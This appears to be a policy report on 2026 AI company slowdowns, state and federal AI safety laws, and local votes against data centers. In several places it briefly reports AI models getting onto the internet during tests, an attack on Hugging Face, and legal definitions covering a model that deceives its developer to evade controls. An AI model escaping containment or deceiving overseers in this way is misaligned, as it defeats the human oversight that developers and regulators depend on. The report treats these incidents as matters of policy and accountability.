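Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Following the law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness.

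A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend largely on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability pᵢ at each of n places in a text, then

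perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives the correct word a probability of one in eight every time has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and usually falls steadily as models improve, so it could help companies compare their progress. OpenAI has decided to publish its scores even though they are commercially sensitive.

But perplexity is an odd way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models of the time. On this measure, AI passed people years ago, so somebody would have to choose the limit on other grounds. OpenAI does not propose a number. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI also does not say who would check that companies comply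 or what would happen if one did not. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### How much the companies slowed down

Each slowdown affected only part of a company's work, and nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

| Slowdown | What stopped | How long | What continued | Evidence |
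|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until August 28 | GPT-6 Astra's release, which began on September 3 | OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and external hacking evaluations | Several weeks for the reinforcement learning | Releases of Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September | Anthropic's account |
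| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Products already on sale | OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI, October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Press report |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, and releases of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's account, including a stock-market filing |

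On October 26, before selling its shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in such a filing could bring legal penalties. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, accepts that there was a delay but objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. That is a good reason for caution about the delay's exact length. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions in future if companies let them see training schedules and publish what they find.

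Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", given how close American developers are to one another, but it looks smaller compared with the company's own acceleration. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a company doubled its speed but stopped completely for six weeks of the year, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. That is 77% more than it made the year before. Anthropic did not stop completely, so it probably lost less progress than this hypothetical company.

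### Why they slowed down

Incidents are the cause with the strongest evidence. OpenAI began its September pause on the day its model got onto the internet and spent the pause looking for similar weaknesses. The August pauses came within weeks of the July break-ins, and Amodei gave the Hugging Face breach as one of his two reasons for pacing. Anthropic's November delay fits this explanation less well, because Amodei says no specific incident caused it. But the earlier incidents probably influenced him, since he had argued in September that every frontier developer should act as if the breach had happened to it.

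Staff pressure is harder to assess. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' letter and linked to it, so the letter at least supplied the language of the debate. But he had also signed the letter, so it is unclear how much the employees persuaded him and how much he already agreed with them. Huamani and Chan report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the public agreement among AI leaders in September came soon after a former researcher warned about the technology's dangers. The researcher may have influenced the discussion, but the timing alone does not show that a company changed its plans as a result.

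Public alarm may have influenced AI companies through the prospect of new laws. The Business Times reported that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. This helps explain why Amodei published detailed legislative principles at the end of November, weeks before a new Congress was due to meet. The election result cannot have caused Anthropic to delay pretraining, because its October filing shows that it had decided to do so before anyone voted, but the expectation of that result might have contributed.

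There were commercial reasons to slow down too. Better security for model weights protects Anthropic's most valuable property, and a reputation for caution may attract researchers and customers. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this doesn't prove investors approved, because index funds had to buy the shares that day and the price had fallen the week before. Slowing down can also cost a company money. Amodei said Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The companies delayed future models and mostly kept selling current ones, so commercial interest seems to better explain what they chose to slow than why they slowed at all.

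The open letters and street protests probably had little direct effect. The companies ignored both letters at the time, and they slowed down in 2026 only after their own accidents. The campaigners may still have made it easier for others to act, because by then politicians, journalists and many employees knew the arguments for slowing down.

### What rivals did meanwhile

Google kept releasing models. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon on October 1, followed by Carbon and Hydrogen, and on November 18 it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Neon ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index and first on the firm's coding index. Google says Neon acted outside its assigned task in 0.09% of cases in safety tests, but nobody had independently verified that figure when Mediasat's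 *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) appeared.

Google's releases do not show that it took up work that Anthropic had given up. Google must have started developing these models well before Amodei announced the delay, and several versions released close together do not necessarily mean several large training runs. Better evidence would be Google or OpenAI moving computing power or staff into training because Anthropic was waiting. Companies rarely publish such decisions, and a six-week delay might end before a rival could respond.

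The delay to Mythos is a more useful case because it lasted about four months. If Amodei's account is right, rivals closed some of the gap during that time, which they could do by continuing at their normal speed. The delay still kept the most capable model off the market until June, or until a rival could match it. Restraint by a leader can give the public some time even when the leader loses part of its advantage. Once the others have caught up, further delay by one company gives the public much less time.

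### Too much regulation or too little restraint

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, replied to Amodei's September essay by telling the companies to go ahead and slow down, saying they did not need Washington's permission. He accused them of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports the reply at length. Sacks also suspected a commercial motive for slowing down. He would rather hold the companies to product liability than require them to get approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

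Sacks is right that Anthropic can slow down on its own, and it later did so slightly. But competitors that agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, so a joint slowdown could well need the government's help. Amodei responds that liability should work alongside regulation.

Others distrust the people who would enforce the rules. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan column, claims that people with financial and personal ties to Anthropic would end up supervising the whole industry. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams would keep new competitors out, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) comes from a different political direction. He welcomes regulation but does not want the industry to police itself, and he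 points out that Anthropic was already winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down.

The charge of capture is partly plausible. A leading company gains if a slowdown preserves its lead, and a new company would face the heaviest rules just as it began to threaten established companies. But some of Amodei's proposals would be strange choices for a company that wanted protection. He opposes preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on the same subject, even though a single national standard would usually be cheaper to follow. He would also let officials block Anthropic's own models. METR, one of the evaluators, found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, which did not help a company calling for restraint. Congress could reduce the risk of capture further by setting rules on who may fund evaluators or work for them.

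Other critics think the companies are doing far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and says that Amodei proposes to slow to 85. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if we are six generations of Claude away from losing control, a 14-day wait after each one would add only 84 days. He calls even that optimistic, because it assumes that nothing else advances during the wait. On the same assumptions, the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants from Congress would add 12 to 18 months, which is roughly the extra time Amodei said in September would make a large difference. So the strength of Häggström's objection depends a lot on whether Congress acts.

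Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but doubts that Amodei's other principles would restrain an unwilling company. The major developers already test their models, and a company could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law without revealing much. He also says evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would know this. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that every relevant company and country joined. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause.

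Häggström goes further and thinks Anthropic should stop whatever its rivals do. Supporters call this position "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA) and apply it to individual employees as well as companies. The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin replied in its defense. Häggström's moral principle is that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. That settles the question only if stopping would cause a delay. Anthropic's researchers could move to other developers, as OpenAI's staff nearly did in 2023, and its customers could switch to other models. AI development as a whole would then be delayed much less than Anthropic's own work. But if a leading company gave up its business because it thought the danger was too great, legislators and rivals would have unusually strong evidence that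 it was sincere, and no frontier developer has yet tried this.

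## State AI laws and the attempts to override them

A law can bind all AI companies at once, while a company that stops on its own leaves its rivals free to continue. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so American developers are bound mostly by state rules. California, New York and Illinois now regulate these companies directly. President Trump and much of the industry want one national standard instead, and since 2025 they have tried to override state laws through preemption.

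### California's first bill, SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Encode, a youth organization that Sneha Revanur had founded at 15. The bill applied mainly to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), developers of these models would have had several duties:

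- Before training a model, a company would have to protect it from theft, write a safety plan, and be able to shut down the training and every copy it controlled.
- Before using or releasing the model, the company would have to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
- From 2026, the company would have to hire an independent auditor every year.
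- It would have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or use it internally except to train or test it. The attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to stop a violation. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

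The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May. After the industry objected, Wiener dropped a proposed new agency and the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state. He also required companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters, instead of providing "reasonable assurance". The weakened bill passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9 in late August. Opposition in the Senate had grown despite the concessions.

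Both sides paid for polls. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, surveyed Californians three times that summer and found support rising from 59% to 70%. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favor and 46% against. The Chamber's pollsters warned respondents of fines of tens of millions of dollars on small startups, though few startups could spend $100 million training a model. The 42-point gap in support suggests that many people had no firm view of the bill and were reacting to the pollster's description.

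Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies publicly supported it, including some whose employers opposed it.

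Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law based on a model's cost and computing power would miss smaller models that could be just as dangerous, and would give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected to strict rules for "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Meeting both objections would require a law that covers more models but fewer uses.

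The campaigners had won over both houses of the legislature, but one person, Governor Gavin Newsom, could still block the bill. Overriding his veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, and the bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of that. Newsom asked a group of experts led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li to help write new safeguards. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had spoken out against SB 1047 and that her AI startup had raised $230 million.

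### What the states enacted

Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and release a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

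New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It was written by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, whom an industry-funded political group later set out to defeat. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of it with the text of California's SB 53. The legislators resisted, and she signed a compromise that December. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to the same large developers as SB 53 but requires more detailed safety plans. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers, who pay for it.

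The table compares each state's stricter bill with the law it ended up with.

| | Earlier bill | Law |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No use or release | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger |
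| Highest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| **New York** | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No release | No ban |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

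For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, California's highest fine for a first serious violation fell from $100 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to all of the law's duties. SB 53 also kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticized for missing small models, and added a revenue test that narrowed the law further, so his stated objection to the threshold explains little of what changed. The main difference is that SB 53 lets companies decide whether to release a model.

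Some of what SB 1047's supporters wanted has since become law. In the summer of 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). In September, Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent AI audits in California. A defeated bill can still influence later ones, but the companies had two more years without compulsory audits.

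### The ten-year ban

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 260 state legislators had already objected. Seventeen Republican governors asked the Senate to remove the ban. Amodei also opposed it, arguing that ten years was far too long when AI was changing so quickly.

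Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, briefly agreed to a five-year version of the ban with exceptions for child safety and artists' rights. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment on July 1, 2025. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Still, state officials of both parties had defended their powers, which made this a harder fight for the companies than persuading one governor.

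Republican leaders in the House tried again that autumn, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but could not get enough support.

### Pressure from the White House and the courts

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the administration can sue, withhold money or pressure state politicians.

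White House pressure stopped a state AI bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, had proposed a law much like SB 53. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it considered "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not ruin his political career, although voters may have had other reasons to choose him. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

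A 2024 Colorado law prohibited discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case in April, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while a request to suspend it was pending, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. The lawsuit probably hastened the change but was not its only cause, since Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

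xAI did less well in Minnesota, which banned services that make realistic nude images of identifiable people, with fines of up to $500,000. The company sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department supported it. On September 4, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not consider whether the law violated the First Amendment. xAI has appealed.

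In July, the Federal Trade Commission also proposed a policy statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict, but it had not adopted the statement by late November. A year after Trump's order, the administration had helped defeat one frontier AI bill and weaken a law on discrimination, but no court had struck down a state law on frontier safety.

Federal pressure may also have discouraged other states. By July 1, 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025, although the number of laws fell only from 121 to 109. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) also found a shift toward child safety and data centers, which Trump's order had exempted from preemption. Legislators may have chosen these subjects because they were safer, but parents and residents were pressing for laws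 on them anyway, and states that stood to lose more broadband money were not clearly less likely to act.

### Preemption in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that offered safety rules in exchange for preemption. The largest developers would face audits twice a year and fines of up to $1 million a day, much more than under any of the state laws in the table. The draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers wrote to oppose the freeze, warning that companies would use it in court to challenge many kinds of state laws.

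Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. On November 19, after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, Trahan published a revised outline with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state rules but leave stronger ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

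Floor preemption would give companies much less of what they want. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues for one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. He says that differing definitions and duties are especially expensive for small businesses, and that some services might withdraw from the strictest states. Fiefia replied at a December 1 debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers's point about small businesses is reasonable for laws on chatbots or hiring software. It is weaker for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because small businesses fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. Any federal bill would also need President Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

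### How far a state law can reach

A state can regulate what companies sell to its residents, even if those companies are based elsewhere. In 2023, the US Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. To avoid SB 53, a developer would have to give up its Californian customers, not just move its headquarters to Texas. Developers also train one model for the whole world, so a precaution taken during training protects everyone, although they can add an age check for users in a single state.

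The threat to relocate therefore mainly influences politicians, who worry about losing jobs and tax revenue. Newsom began his veto message by pointing out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

State laws are harder to apply to foreign competitors. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold in SB 53. Newer Chinese models may exceed that threshold, but an American state would struggle to investigate a company in Hangzhou. People can also download open models and run them without dealing with the developer.

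These laws let companies write their own safety plans and change them, as long as they publish the changes and give reasons. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause nearly two months after the law took effect. Vague plans are also hard to enforce. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the group had misread the plan.

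Under the rules on incident reports, a company also might not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026, which began during a test and injured nobody. The RAISE Act counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test. SB 1047 would probably have covered such an attack, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

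SB 53's $1 million fine would also have given Bonta much less leverage than the more general laws he used to sue OpenAI over that attack.

### What developers did after the laws passed

No frontier developer appears to have left California or New York because of these laws, and OpenAI promised in 2025 to stay in California. Record investment in Californian AI companies in 2026 also makes departures look unlikely. This evidence doesn't show SB 1047 would have been harmless, since its bans and fines never took effect.

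There is also no good evidence that a state law delayed a release. The pauses of August and September 2026 followed security incidents, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials block a model. By contrast, the federal government used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. Lau and colleagues report that legislators in both parties complained and asked about the legal basis for the decision.

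State laws have most clearly changed what companies publish. Anthropic, for example, released a compliance plan for SB 53 in December 2025. But most large developers already had voluntary safety policies, and Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it required practices the company already followed. The law makes it riskier for a company to ignore its own plan or stop publishing one, which may matter more when competition gets tighter. So far, though, it is hard to point to a safety practice that a developer adopted only because of a state law.

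These laws might still make a slowdown easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies are more willing to slow down when they can see what their rivals are doing. But under SB 53, companies report on their internal models to the state in confidence, so their rivals don't get that information. Audits could help more if the auditors published enough for companies to compare their progress with their rivals'.

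### The argument about China

Trump's executive order aims to "sustain and enhance" American leadership in AI through light and uniform rules (quoted in JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*). Its supporters fear that American developers will spend time and money complying with 50 sets of state rules while Chinese companies get ahead. Trump wrote in November 2025 that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

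This is another argument about substitution, and it depends on how much the laws slow American companies. Schruers's trade group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it provides little evidence about whether SB 53 delays a frontier model.

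Writing a safety plan and reporting incidents costs very little compared with training a frontier model. These duties are unlikely to erase a lead of six to nine months, particularly while Chinese developers are short of advanced chips. China also regulates its own companies, which must pass a government security assessment and register many public chatbots before launching them. The argument would be stronger against a state law that stopped companies from training or releasing models for months. SB 1047 might have done that to a dangerous model, but the laws that states have enacted do not.

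### The European comparison

The European Union's AI Act came from institutions more distant from voters than US state legislatures are. The European Commission, whose members voters do not elect, proposed it in 2021. The elected European Parliament and ministers from the national governments approved it in 2024. No governor could veto the law, but an ordinary citizen had less chance of influencing it than a Californian has of influencing a state bill by calling a state senator's office.

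The European rules are stricter in some ways. Their main safety duties for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

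Companies still won delays. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the act for two years. A year later, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025.

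Developers can also keep a product out of Europe while still developing it elsewhere. In 2024, Meta released a new image-interpreting Llama model in the United States but withheld it from European users, blaming unpredictable regulation.

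## Data center votes and the 2026 US midterm elections

State laws on frontier AI mostly regulate what developers disclose. Towns and counties have an older, blunter power over the same companies, which need land, permits and electricity for their data centers. On November 3, 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, voters in dozens of communities used this power directly. Nearly all the local votes went against data centers, but too late to affect much of the computing capacity that AI companies expect to use in the next two years.

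### What the local measures did

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers that day and favored new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review (2026). Another figure in circulation, 46 out of 47, covers the year up to then. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) took it from a tally that the reference site Ballotpedia published on November 4. That tally includes earlier votes, such as one in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where 66% of voters chose to require public approval for expensive tax-funded development districts (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). The industry won only one measure in each count.

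Some trackers counted 44 or 45 measures on November 3, probably because they used different rules. About half were in Ohio. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists 21 there, excluding recall votes, or 18 if we count the city of Wilmington's four referendums as one.

Mother Jones reported that citizens started more than half of the measures nationwide by petition and elected officials proposed the rest. Seven of Ohio's 21 measures banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 20,000 American homes. The table gives examples of the main types.

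| Type of limit | Example | Vote for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Hubbard, Ohio | 76% |
| Ban above 25 megawatts | Sunbury, Ohio | 79% |
| Ten-year moratorium | Emporia, Kansas, for data centers using over 100,000 gallons of water a day | Passed |
| Public vote on each large project | Grove City, Ohio | 54.6% |
| Conditions on tax incentives | Perry, Ohio, where developers must post a bond to back their promises | 87% |
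| Reversal of a rezoning decision | Wilmington, Ohio, for more than 500 acres | At least 79% |

Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also removed three city commissioners, and voters in Urbana removed their mayor. Each recall passed with at least 70% of the vote. Officials in other towns now have a personal reason to hesitate before approving a data center.

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where Applied Digital is building a large data center. Michael Swartz, a resident, needed 40 signatures for a measure to slow such projects and collected 91 in three days. But the mayor and the chamber of commerce opposed it, and about three-fourths of voters rejected it. The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* quotes a councilman who feared the developer would remove its site from the town, which would then lose the tax revenue.

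A score of 40 out of 41 exaggerates the strength of national feeling, because these votes mostly took place where opponents had already organized. Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted about 266,000 votes on the local measures, 77% of them for restrictions, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. By comparison, some 110 million people voted in the 2022 midterms. National polls also show opposition to data centers, though. In an August survey by the news site Heatmap, 75% of respondents opposed a data center in their community, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The article also listed two more local votes, one in Arkansas on December 1 about financing data centers and one in North Dakota on December 15 about prohibiting them.

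### Trenton, Ohio, from petition to lawsuit

In July 2026, five residents of Trenton, a small city in southwest Ohio, filed a petition to ban data centers above 25 megawatts. They had 336 valid signatures. The city council said they needed 820, or 10% of registered voters. The residents said they needed only 128, or 10% of the 1,277 people who voted in the last city election, in 2025. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026) reports that the state's supreme court agreed with the residents on September 1. Low turnout in the 2025 election therefore made it much easier for them to force a vote.

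The developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data center for Amazon in Trenton's industrial park. City leaders proposed a property tax cut, cheaper membership at the new YMCA and a freeze on some new taxes until 2035, but only if voters rejected the ban, according to WVXU's *Data centers are on the ballot in Trenton* (2026). About 80% voted for the ban anyway.

Whether the ban applies to the Prologis project depends on vested rights, which let a developer finish an approved project under the old rules. The city had issued zoning certificates and building permits months before the vote. The lawyer Nick Owens, whose group Conserve Ohio helped with the campaign, argues that Prologis may not have secured these rights because it has done only site work. Ohio courts have not settled when a developer acquires them for a project this large, he says in WCPO's *Trenton voters approve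 Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*. If Prologis does not have vested rights, it can build only a tenth of what it planned.

After the vote, those lawyers asked the city to revoke the zoning certificate. Prologis sued the city in federal court on November 12, arguing that the ban is unconstitutional and cannot stop a project it has spent more than $42 million on, according to WVXU's *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban* (2026). A week later, residents asked to join the case because they did not trust the city to defend a ban it had opposed, writing in their motion that "the foxes are in the hen house," according to WVXU's *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge* (2026).

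Opponents have a better chance of stopping a second Amazon project, which had no permits. Amazon had wanted Trenton to annex about 600 acres from two neighboring townships for 18 buildings. The city dropped that effort before the vote, but Amazon could still apply to the townships. A week after the election, zoning boards for one of them, St. Clair, approved an amendment to keep data centers out. One resident, John Glenn, had much more influence on that decision than a single voter had on Trenton's ban. He lived near the site, asked officials how to get involved, and learned of an empty seat on the township's zoning commission. WCPO's *Saint Clair Township moves to block data centers* reports that he pushed for the rules after he was appointed.

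Local campaigns can also fail in court or become expensive. Residents of Wilmington gathered enough signatures for stricter zoning rules in a week and a half, but Ohio's supreme court kept the measure off the ballot because one clause would have let people sue data centers over violations. WYSO's *Wilmington data center ordinance can't be added to November ballot* (2026) reports that they must collect signatures again. In Urbana, the developer Thor Equities sued over earlier restrictions and then offered the city $50 million to settle. If the city keeps fighting the lawsuit and loses, it could owe more than $100 million in damages, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). Holzman reported in *The Place Where a Candidate Promising to Do Less on Data Centers* that Emporia was still waiting for a court to decide whether its vote was legal.

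### How much computing capacity is at stake

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans across the country had delayed only three projects by the election. Those projects have a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts the industry expects to bring online by 2027.

To see what 6% might mean for the pace of AI, suppose that developers' computing capacity doubles every year and that the delays remove 6% of it. Developers would then reach any given capacity later by

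log₂(1/0.94) ≈ 0.09 years,

or about a month. Even this could be too high for the training of frontier models, because a developer that is short of power can cut back on other uses first. It could also be too low, because the 2.3 gigawatts cover only formal bans, and officials often refuse a single project without passing one.

A broader count by Data Center Watch found that local opposition blocked eight projects and delayed nine, together worth $98 billion, between March and June 2025. The group is part of a company that sells risk analysis to AI companies. The report's author told Mother Jones (*New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers*, 2025) that the rise in opposition partly reflects more construction and more press coverage. The $98 billion also includes delayed projects, so most of that capacity may still be built.

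Ohio has more than 200 data centers planned or under construction, and those with permits will largely go ahead. Praveen Agrawal, who runs the Indian operations of the bank OakNorth, told NDTV (2026) that capacity already under construction should keep new models on schedule through 2028. He sees more risk for projects planned after that. This is one executive's forecast, but it is consistent with vested rights, under which new bans mostly affect projects not yet approved.

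Companies can also build smaller data centers or build elsewhere. A 25-megawatt cap still allows small data centers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their largest ones face delays. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) suggests that large companies could move to states with fewer restrictions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, cites Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as evidence that bans drive data centers abroad, but the evidence is weak because Google might have expanded there anyway. If bans do drive data centers abroad, American voters lose their leverage over those data centers.

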